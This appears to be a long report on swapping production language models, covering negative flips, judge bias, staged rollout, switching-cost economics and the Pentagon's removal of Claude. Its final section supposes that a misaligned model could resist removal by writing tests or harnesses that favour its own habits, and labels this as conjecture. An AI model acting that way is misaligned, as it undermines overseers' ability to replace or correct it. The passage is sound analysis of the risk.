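### Sixty new mistakes behind a better score

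Suppose the shop runs both systems on 1,000 recorded cases. The old one gets 850 right and the new one 860.

| | New system right | New system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 790 | 60 | 850 |
| Old system wrong | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The new system corrects 70 old mistakes (positive flips) and makes 60 new ones (negative flips):

negative flip rate = 60 / 850 = 7.1%

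So about one in 14 customers who would have had a correct answer now gets a wrong one, although the average went up.

It isn't even clear that the new system is more accurate. McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same cases, looks only at the 130 cases where one was right and the other wrong. If the systems were equally accurate, flips in each direction would be equally likely, as with a fair coin. The test statistic is

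(70 − 60)² / (70 + 60) = 0.77

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 for the difference to count as reliable at the usual 5% level. With 130 answers flipping between right and wrong, that takes a split of about 77 to 53. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −1.2 to +3.2 points, so the new system could be slightly worse or noticeably better. The shop also can't use the test to decide whether 60 new mistakes are acceptable, because that depends on whether they are a nuisance, such as missed handovers to a person, or cost money, such as wrong refunds.

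The flip measure comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in fine-tuned language models. They retrained an adapter on the same data after an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, while 10.3% of all cases flipped from right to wrong.

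Both papers divide by all cases, which would give 6.0% in the shop's example instead of 7.1%. The Llama figure is 14% when divided by the cases the old model got right, about the same as for Heirloom's distilled film-tagging adapters. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, also divide by the old model's correct answers. Across five updates of small open-weight models, they found rates of 3% to 24% on school mathematics and 25% to 29% on a hard multiple-choice test. The old models got at most 42% of the multiple-choice test right, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses that a new model would repeat only by chance.

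### Separating real losses from chance

Some flips are ordinary variation between runs. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured real changes by asking three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change passed a statistical test.

| Upgrade and test | Change in accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
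|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every upgrade Xu and Wu studied, the new model did reliably worse than the old one on some questions. The share of such questions is probably lower in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models often succeed on one try and fail on another.

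With one answer per question, a team would have seen 175 apparent negative flips. Only 87 of these were reliable losses, and eight were on questions where the new model was reliably better. The single answers also missed more than half of the 202 reliable losses. Each case therefore needs several runs on both systems. Comparing two runs of the old system is a useful control. If 45 cases pass in the first run and fail in the second, most of the 60 negative flips may be noise.

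The losses may also be concentrated in a few types of task. *CASPER* (2026) divided a coding agent's tests into 52 slices and found that 13 got worse after one change of model and seven got worse after a change within the same model family. The shop should therefore break down its flips by type of case, as it did with the scores.

If a retrained fine-tune has too many negative flips, more training can remove some. Echterhoff and colleagues continued training the new adapter, using the old fine-tuned model as a guide wherever the adapter predicted the wrong token. On HellaSwag, negative flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1% of all cases and accuracy rose to 79.5%. The method helped little when the new model was already much better than the old one, and the researchers did not test it between models with different vocabularies.

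### When the tests favor the old model

A test suite built around one model can score its successor unfairly, because the reference answers may be the old model's own replies. Scoring new replies by their similarity to those references penalizes correct answers in different words and rewards repeated mistakes. Staff should check the references and score replies on facts and actions, such as the right order number and refund. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) likewise checks for new factual errors, weakened refusals and leaked private data without requiring identical text.

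The choice of cases can be one-sided too. If most came from the old model's failures, the suite will cover that model's weaknesses better than the new model's. The shop can correct this by adding failures from the new model's trial runs.

A pass mark may also be based only on the old model's score. A mark of 85% would let the new system through with all 60 of its new mistakes. It is safer to set limits by the consequences of mistakes, for example no disclosure of another customer's order and no more wrong refunds than before. Scores can also depend on how strictly the test checks formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol's loss of 3.9 points on following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu's scoring tolerated small formatting differences. The strict score is the right one if the shop's software can't read the reply, but the gap between the two scores shows that the output format is what needs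 fixing.

### A judge from the old model's family

Many teams have a language model grade the answers, and this judge may give higher scores to other models from its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this tendency in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In *UDA* (2025), judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

Some of this apparent favoritism may be deserved, because a good model can be right to score its own answers highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with separate, more trustworthy judgments. The evidence of favoritism is weaker when expert labels are used for comparison. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that a Claude judge wrongly accepted Claude's failed web tasks 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks (95% interval 0.6 to 10.7).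 But a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often, and most of the 14 comparisons showed no clear effect.

A judge related to only one of the two systems is still an avoidable risk. The shop can use a judge from a third family, or one from each system's family, and see whether they agree. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has a useful design that can separate family preference from self-preference, because it varies the judge's family systematically and never asks a judge to score its own output.

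Even an unrelated judge can give misleading results, because its error rate may depend on the model it grades. Li had three judges assess code patches from 35 agents without running the code, then compared their verdicts with software test results. For a typical agent, the judges accepted between 40% and 66% of the patches that failed the tests. They accepted more of the stronger agents' failed patches, perhaps because a strong model's wrong answer looks more convincing.

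A small example shows what this does to a comparison. Suppose both of the shop's systems get 70% of cases right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from either. It accepts 40% of the old system's wrong answers but 60% of the new one's:

old: 0.9 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 75%

new: 0.9 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 81%

The new system seems six points better although nothing has improved. Correcting the scores with the error rates measured on the old system doubles this false gain to 12 points. The correction subtracts 0.4 from the new score and divides by 0.9 − 0.4, which gives 82%, while the old system comes out at its true 70%.

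In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The uncorrected judges ranked the 35 agents roughly as the tests did, but their decisions differed from the tests' in 11 of 60 comparisons between an old version and a new one. In eight of those 11, the judges reported an improvement that the test results did not establish. One change to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered its test score by only 0.4 points, while two judges scored the new version 8.0 and 9.6 points higher.

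The remedy is to have people label both systems' answers to the same cases. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's scores made Li's intervals only 5% narrower, so the judge can't replace much of the human labelling. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes a framework that also calibrates automatic scores against a limited number of human judgments. The software company Verint applied it to a service with 5.3 million interactions a month. Li's results suggest that people should judge answers from every candidate model.

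People also have to agree on what counts as success. On a set of customer-service tasks, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalized a procedural habit that the official scoring ignores. A team that cares about such habits should include them in its scoring rules before the test.

### Comparing whole agent runs

An agent can issue the same refund twice and still write a perfect reply. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports this kind of failure on 711 business workflows. Every GPT-5.6 configuration scored below the matching GPT-5.5 one, even though two of the new models had beaten GPT-5.5 on most public agent tests. The new models usually found the right information but then created duplicate records or made other unnecessary changes. On workflows that GPT-5.5 completed reliably and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two thirds of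 the failures involved unnecessary actions or writing the wrong values. The workflows are private and Toloka promotes its own model ranking, so this is weaker evidence than a public test. Still, the shop can easily check for the fault by comparing the order database after each run with its expected state.

The shop should also compare failed tool calls, broken rules, running time and cost. *AgentLens* (2026) gives a judge the complete records of two runs and asks about one quality at a time, such as tool use or compliance with instructions. This can reveal differences that an overall grade would hide. But two agents that fail in the same way tie, so the shop still needs fixed checks for serious errors.

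An average can also hide how much the cost of some requests has risen. On Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the figure for the 5% of requests that used the most tokens rose from about 3,300 to at least 5,600. They cite OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who acknowledged that the company had watched average and median use before the launch and missed cases with much higher use.

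For agents, a few repeat runs may not be enough. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran three coding agents on GLM-5.3 and its smaller Flash version, 52 times each per model. The larger model scored higher, but only by about as much as scores typically differ between runs. The paper estimates that detecting this gain takes about 21 runs. The larger model produced a usable result in 144 of 156 runs, compared with 150 for Flash, a difference that would be hidden by averaging only the successful runs.

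### Whether the new model still follows the rules

A new model may know the shop's rules and still break them when a customer insists. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this by giving three open-weight models the same role description, memories and rules, then putting each through workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. The model chose an action, an opponent challenged the choice, and the model chose again. With four versions of the setup and five repeats, the test came to 5,760 runs.

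| Models compared | Difference in compliance (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Rerunning the same model changed its rate by less than a point. The differences between models are small, and the second interval nearly includes zero even before adjusting for multiple comparisons. The 96 test items are multiple-choice variations on only 12 scenarios. Still, the 3.3-point drop from Gemma to GLM would mean 330 more violations in 10,000 such conversations.

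Before the scenarios, all three models expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking them about their intentions would not have revealed any of this. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two. Adding a reminder that the agent's values had survived the change of model did not reliably help.

The shop should test what the agent does when a customer demands a refund after the 30-day limit or claims that a manager has approved it. Catching rare violations requires a large test. If the agent breaks no rule in 300 independent conversations, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1%.

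### Releasing the new system in stages

Recorded tests can't show how customers will react to the new agent, so the shop should expose it to real traffic gradually:

| Stage | What the shop does | What this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Replays saved conversations with recorded tool results | Negative flips, format errors and broken rules |
| Parallel running | Sends live messages to both systems, but uses only the old one's replies and actions | New kinds of question, timeouts and unexpected costs |
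| A small share of traffic | Lets the new system serve, say, 5% of customers | Complaints, repeat contacts and confusing replies |
| Full traffic | Moves everyone to the new system | Rare failures and problems under full load |
| A kept way back | Leaves the old system ready to take over | Damage that appears late, such as wrong refunds found in the monthly accounts |

During parallel running, the harness must intercept the new agent's refunds and address changes so they have no effect. The comparison is less informative after the first reply, because the customer's next message responds to the old agent. When a small share of customers is sent to the new agent, the shop should assign customers at random, keep each one on the same system, and compare the two groups over the same days. The shop should decide in advance what will stop the release, such as a single privacy breach.

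Sending only a small share of conversations to the new model protects most customers, but rare faults take longer to appear. If the shop handles 2,000 conversations a day, a 5% share is 100. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would take 30 days to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At full traffic, that takes a day and a half. Because a rare fault may first appear after everyone has moved, the shop must still be able to switch back to the old model then.

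A rollback should restore the old model, adapter, prompt, tool definitions and harness together, because any mixture of old and new parts is another untested system. The shop should rehearse the rollback before it needs one. Sending only risky requests back to the old model is less promising. Sheng and Lu sent back 10% of requests in three tests, and only one test showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points on 164 programming problems.

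All of this depends on the old model still running. *When the Model Retires* found that four in five genuine replacements of retired models in open-source applications came after the old model was no longer available, too late to run the two models in parallel or switch back. A team moving from GPT-4.1 mini would be unable to return to it from 14 January. Its fallback would then have to be another available model that has passed the same tests, with a prompt and harness ready for it.

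## What a swap costs and when it pays

With a gateway, switching models can take one line of code, but the rest of the work takes most companies weeks. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports this from an October 2026 survey by the technology site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the previous 12 months while keeping the application around it.

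### What companies report

Among respondents whose companies had swapped a model, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. For 55%, the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45% said their company either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the original model. This group made up about one in five of all respondents, including those whose companies had never swapped.

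The survey had no questions about which parts companies reworked, why they swapped or whether they used a gateway, so it can't show how the weeks were divided among prompts, tools, harness and testing. It also measured time instead of money, and three weeks of work costs five times as much for a team of five as for one engineer.

The percentages are imprecise because the samples in this survey series are self-selected and fairly small. The June survey on running agents had 101 respondents (VentureBeat, *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*), and in August 162 enterprises named their main agent platform (Marshall, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, 2026). If October's survey had about 160 respondents, about 75 of them had swapped a model, and sampling error alone could put the true share of troubled swaps between 34% and 56%.

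In a survey by the automation company Zapier, described in the trade publication Pipeline, 89% of executives believed they could switch AI vendors within four weeks. Two thirds had attempted a migration, and 58% of those said it had failed or taken much more effort than they expected. Executives' answers evidently depend a lot on the question, since 71% of the 1,000 executives in an IBM study, covered in IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, said that switching their main vendor or model would be difficult.

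Leaving a provider can involve far more than changing one model. Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi model world* (2026) warns that a company's agent definitions can end up in one provider's format, and that the company may be unable to export its agents' memory and conversations faithfully. Stacklok is a software company that promotes an open agent platform whose parts customers can move between vendors, so it has an interest in this warning. Zapier and IBM also sell products and services to companies that use several vendors, so VentureBeat's figures on completed swaps are the better guide, though the sample is small.

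### What PayPal and Box learned

PayPal has changed the model in one of its applications many times, according to Ren Zhang, its head of AI product. For a shopping agent, the company fine-tuned a smaller, faster model. In internal testing, before the agent reached customers, accuracy improved, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, because fine-tuning takes a specialist team and has to be repeated for each new model. It now combines some fine-tuning with off-the-shelf models.

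Zhang's reason is how often the cost recurs. A fine-tune that takes a month to build may be worthwhile if the base model lasts two years, but not if the company wants a new model every six months. The cost also grows with the number of fine-tunes, as with the provider mentioned earlier that has to retrain 2,000 adapters. PayPal's choice doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally a waste, because accuracy was also disappointing in the case the company describes.

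Ben Kus, chief technology officer of Box, which sells software for storing and managing business documents, says swapping models can cause problems because engineers tailor an application to its first model, and a new one may behave differently. He says executives often assume a newer model will give better results, and are often wrong. In his experience, the leading models are all very good and the harness makes the largest difference, so Box now tests combinations of harness and model.

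If Kus is right about the leading models, price will often be a stronger reason to swap than quality. On 9 November, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at a price 20% lower than the version it replaced.

### A half-life of six weeks

Usage data, by contrast, suggest that teams change models quickly. Vercel, which runs a gateway that gives developers access to models from many providers, found that use of a model peaks within four weeks of its release and has a half-life of about six weeks (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*). Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* reports that three in four teams that used the model have moved to another within a month of the peak. Of the teams that move, four in five choose a newer model and six in ten choose one from a different lab.

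The two sets of figures can't describe the same group of applications. If three quarters of the companies in VentureBeat's survey had left a model within a month of its peak, far more than 47% would have switched models in a year. One likely reason for the difference, which Clubic points to, is that gateway customers are only part of the market and chose a product whose main attraction is easy switching.

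Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) describes the gateway traffic as coming from production applications, so dismissing it as experiments would be too simple. But some kinds of production work are much easier to move than others. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume cost per token falls* shows that when DeepSeek's models took a large share of tokens from Google's in July, the change was mostly in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants.

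Some teams also switch models without changing provider. In August, nine in ten teams that used Claude Fable 5 on the gateway cut back their use of it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. They most often moved to Claude Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token.

A team can also use the latest model for new features and leave older features on the model they already use. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, described a similar distinction to VentureBeat. Bist would happily let a small model finish what a larger one had started in an open-source coding challenge, but would probably keep the existing model in a production system.

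Companies that swap easily also swap more often, so they account for a large share of all swaps. Suppose 100 companies swapped a model last year. Thirteen of them swapped every month with almost no effort, which makes 156 swaps. The other 87 swapped once, and needed real engineering to do it. Nearly two thirds of all swaps are then easy, so a gateway would record mainly easy swaps even though most companies in a survey would report hard ones.

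Both findings can therefore be true. Figures from two investors suggest that a minority of customers stay with a model after most have left. According to Tunguz's *The AI Colander*, models keep from under 10% to about 40% of their customers at month five. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* attributes many of the departures to developers who test each new release and usually find that it doesn't solve their problem any better. Those who do switch for a new capability tend not to switch back, according to a16z's *State of AI*.

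The gateway data don't show how much engineering came before a switch or whether the answers got worse afterwards. For an established application like the shop's support agent, VentureBeat's survey is a better guide. Even customers who let software choose the model for each request try it with one team first and make it the default only if the answers stay as good and costs fall, according to Varun Talwar of Tetrate, which sells such a router.

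### When the saving covers the cost

Suppose the shop pays $40,000 a month for its model and could halve that with a cheaper one. The figures here are invented, apart from the 45% chance of trouble, which comes from VentureBeat's survey. The engineering takes one person six weeks and costs $24,000, and running both systems in parallel costs $10,000. If the first attempt fails, the shop has to do the engineering again:

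expected cost = 24,000 + 10,000 + 0.45 × 24,000 = $44,800

break-even time = 44,800 / 20,000 = 2.2 months

This is an average over good and bad outcomes. If the first attempt works, the swap costs $34,000 and pays for itself in 1.7 months. If it doesn't, the swap costs $58,000 and takes 2.9 months to pay for itself.

The calculation is somewhat optimistic, because some of the companies in the 45% went back to the old model and saved nothing. If all of the 45% had gone back instead of reworking the application, the expected cost would fall to $34,000 and the expected saving to $11,000 a month (55% of $20,000), so breaking even would take 3.1 months.

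The result depends mostly on how much the shop saves and how long it can use the new model. This table keeps the expected cost at $44,800:

| Monthly saving | Break-even time | Net result after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 22.4 months | −$38,800 | −$32,800 | −$20,800 |
| $5,000 | 9.0 months | −$29,800 | −$14,800 | +$15,200 |
| $10,000 | 4.5 months | −$14,800 | +$15,200 | +$75,200 |
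| $20,000 | 2.2 months | +$15,200 | +$75,200 | +$195,200 |

A business that saves $2,000 a month would lose money on the swap even if the new model stayed in use for a year. The engineering takes about as long for a small application as for a large one, so swapping to save money makes the most sense for heavy users.

OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and the March 2026 snapshot of GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027, after a little over 12. Few customers swap on release day, so they rarely get all of that time. A company that moved to GPT-5.4 nano at the start of September 2026 would have it for seven months. At a saving of $5,000 a month, it would recover $35,000 of the $44,800 before having to move again. This is a reason to give some preference to the more recent of two similar models.

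A team that changed models every six weeks would have even less time to recover the cost of each swap. Savings of $20,000 a month would come to about $28,000 before the next swap, well below that cost. The teams in Vercel's data must either have much lower swap costs than the shop or be switching for reasons other than price.

Falling prices can shrink the saving too. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month, based on data from companies that manage their spending with Ramp. Part of that drop may come from customers choosing cheaper models. If the prices of both the old and the new model kept falling at that rate, the monthly saving from a swap would also shrink by 21% a month. A swap that began by saving $20,000 a month would still break even in 2.7 months. One that began at $10,000 would need 12 months instead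 of 4.5, and one that began below about $9,400 would never break even. Prices are unlikely to fall that fast for long, but the example is a reason to be wary of any swap that takes most of a year to pay off.

The shop also has to count the cost of wrong answers. At 2,000 conversations a day, it handles about 60,000 a month. If the cheaper model's accuracy is two percentage points lower, it will fail in 1,200 more conversations a month. At $8 of staff time each, those failures cost $9,600, which cuts the monthly saving from $20,000 to $10,400 and nearly doubles the break-even time, to 4.3 months. A drop of a little over four points would eliminate the saving. A more accurate model would reduce the cost of failures, which could justify a swap even if the model's price is no lower.

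All of this assumes that the shop can keep using its current model. If that model is about to become unavailable, the shop has to pay for a swap anyway, so it can only compare the possible successors with each other.

### What lock-in does to prices

Economists call expenses like the shop's $44,800 switching costs. Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) distinguishes the costs of the change itself, the costs of learning a new product, and artificial costs that a seller creates, for example with loyalty discounts. Retuning a prompt resembles a learning cost, because the effort put into the old prompt is worth less with another model. Encrypted reasoning that only one provider can read acts like an artificial cost, whatever the provider's reason for encrypting it.

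Switching costs let a seller charge existing customers more. If the shop expects to use a replacement for 12 months, switching is worth it only if it saves more than about $3,730 a month ($44,800 / 12). Its current provider could charge nearly that much more per month than a rival with an equally good model and still keep the shop.

But the rivals know this too, so before the shop chose its first model, each provider could have offered it a discount, expecting to earn the money back later. With enough competition, the early discount could be as large as the later markup, and the shop would pay about the same in total as it would without switching costs. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs".

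They conclude that competition for new customers can make up for lock-in, but that lock-in more often weakens competition. One reason is that many sellers charge old and new customers the same price. A seller with many locked-in customers must then choose between a high price, which earns more from them, and a low one, which attracts new customers. Switching costs also discourage sellers from trying to win over each other's customers.

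Providers of language models mostly publish one price list for everyone, and the market is still growing, which favors low prices. The recent price cuts suggest strong competition for new work. So far they are better evidence of bargains than of ripoffs, although large customers negotiate privately and may pay different prices. Lock-in can cost a customer money even when no price goes up. Anthropic's 20% cut came with a new version of Claude Fable, so a customer whose application works only with the old version has to do at least some of the work of a swap to get the lower price.

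Avoiding lock-in also costs money. In IBM's study, 72% of executives said they would accept a 20% increase in costs for more strategic flexibility. On the shop's bill of $40,000 a month, that increase would be $96,000 a year, more than the expected cost of two complete swaps. It could still be worth paying as insurance against an outage or a sudden loss of the model, but it would be an expensive way to prepare for an occasional change. The saved test cases and plain-text records described earlier cost far less and remove some of the difficulty of switching.

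### Whether coding agents make swaps cheaper

Much of a swap is editing code and prompts, which coding agents do well. OpenAI now suggests that customers ask its coding agent, Codex, to move a project to the recommended successor model, and provides instructions that the agent can load. It gives no figures with this advice on how often the result works or how many hours it saves. Customers still have to do the testing themselves, as OpenAI tells them to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch.

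The experiments described earlier measured only parts of a migration. Tuning or translating prompts automatically was cheap, but most automatic harness patches did not fix the failures they targeted. The experiments started with a ready-made test set, whereas a real migration also requires finding every place where the application depends on the old model and deciding what counts as a good answer.

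VentureBeat's survey gives little sign that swaps have become much less work so far. Coding agents were already widespread during the 12 months it covered, and 70% of swaps still took weeks. But VentureBeat did not ask whether people or agents did the work, and the swaps might have taken longer without agents. The share of swaps that ran into trouble, 45%, did not change significantly between September and October, though one month is too short to show a trend.

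The shop can at least calculate what such help would be worth. If an agent halved the cost of engineering, including any repeat, the expected cost of the swap would fall from $44,800 to $27,400. A saving of $5,000 a month would then cover that cost in five and a half months instead of nine, just within OpenAI's usual six months' notice. Even if the agent did all the engineering for free, the shop would still pay $10,000 for parallel running, and its staff would still have to label both systems' answers. As engineering gets cheaper, testing becomes a larger share of the cost, so teams that already have a good set of test cases will gain the most from a coding agent.

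## Replacing a model that is unsafe, banned or withdrawn

A swap that loses money can still be unavoidable, and the reason for it affects how a team can carry it out:

| Why the model has to go | Time to replace it | Use of the old model during the move |
|---|---|---|
| The provider withdraws it | Usually months | Normal until the shutdown date |
| A government bans it | Whatever the order allows | Only during a phase-out, if there is one |
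| It turns out to be unsafe | As little as possible | Tests only, with no access to real systems |

An ordinary withdrawal can also become an urgent one, because OpenAI sets no minimum notice when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

### Two kinds of dependence

If the shop has let most of its support staff go, it depends on AI agents to answer 2,000 conversations a day, but any capable model could do the work. The shop depends on one particular model only because its adapter, prompt, tool definitions and harness fit that model.

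Portable artifacts and a tested second model reduce dependence on any one model. If every model becomes unavailable or unacceptable, they don't help, and the shop needs people who can still do the work.

### The Pentagon and Claude

The US Department of Defense faced both kinds of dependence in 2026. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, partly because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

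On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude. A memo of 5 March gave Pentagon components 180 days to do so and extended the ban to contractors' defense work.

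Many civilian agencies acted immediately. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked Claude right away and the Treasury removed it within about a week. On 2 March, the health department was still telling staff to identify what depended on Claude and what might replace it.

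A source close to the software company Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model was the easy part (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Palantir makes Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Operators had to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and check that the replacements worked as expected.

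Users also had to give up what they had learned about Claude's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Forecasts of how long this would take varied widely. Before the ban, Defense One's sources expected at least three months and possibly more than a year. In March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

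On 5 October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, a little over seven months after the order and more than a month past the deadline. That was faster than the more pessimistic forecasts, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon had fully replaced them. In March, an official said staff were using Excel for work that Claude had done, and the Pentagon has published no figures on how much of the old performance the new models restored.

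Opinions conflict on how Claude compares with ChatGPT and Grok. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An IT contractor had told Reuters in March that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and the contractor was anonymous, so neither account is a substitute for testing the models.

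Technical work explains only part of the delay. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to wait, hoping for a settlement. Anthropic offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, until the transition was complete, according to The Washington Times (2026). The switch could be harder for a customer whose supplier refuses to help or has gone out of business.

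The defense company Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single model vendor, according to Defense News' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’*. This was a forecast, but Michael later made a similar point, calling the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

### Two court rulings

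Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also rejected the designation under a statute that requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation even if the motive is good, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slower review of each system that used Claude.

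On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' defense work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

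A ban can apply to a model that works well. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. National Law Review warns that the appeals court's reasoning could extend to ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to cut off customers who don't pay. The case is good evidence about how hard it is to remove an embedded model, but it offers little evidence about how people would treat one they believed to be dangerous.

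### How an unsafe model could stay in use

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its users don't share, could become hard to remove without doing anything to protect itself. Because it does useful work, people build prompts, tools and harnesses around it. Some of these are worth less on any other model, so each addition makes the model harder to remove, even though everyone involved only wants a better product. The first signs of trouble may be ambiguous, and a manager then has to weigh a possible harm against the certain loss of some of that work.

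Suppose the shop fears that its model will leak customer data, and a leak would cost $1 million. A swap that would remove the danger and costs $44,800, as in the earlier example, is worth doing once the chance of a leak exceeds about 4.5%. If more customization tripled the cost of the swap, the shop would wait until the chance exceeded about 13.4%.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI planning to take it. Replacing human work with AI makes sense to each organisation that does it, and those that hold back fall behind their competitors. Institutions that no longer need people's work then have less reason to serve people's interests. The paper is about dependence on AI in general, and the argument about customization applies similar reasoning to dependence on one model.

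In a stronger version of the argument, the model writes the customization itself. When a coding agent optimizes a harness for its own use, the harness comes to suit that model, even if the model isn't trying to avoid replacement. A model that was trying to avoid replacement could go further, for example by writing tests that favor its own habits.

The steps of the argument have very different support:

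| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People customize useful models | Well documented |
| Some customization loses value on another model | Measured, with widely varying losses |
| Users delay the removal of a model they like | Reported at the Pentagon |
| Users keep a model they know to be unsafe because removal costs too much | Conjecture |
| Harnesses that a model writes for itself are harder to move than others | Plausible but untested in the harness studies described earlier |
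| A model customizes its surroundings in order to avoid removal | Conjecture |

The Pentagon case only partly supports the third step, because some users thought the ban was foolish or expected it to end. They might have moved faster if they had feared the model. The department also removed Claude during a war, so the case is evidence of delay rather than permanent entrenchment.

The fifth step would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could have the model that runs an agent and a second model each write a harness for that agent. They could then move both harnesses to a third model and compare the share of its gain that each harness keeps.

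### What makes removal easier

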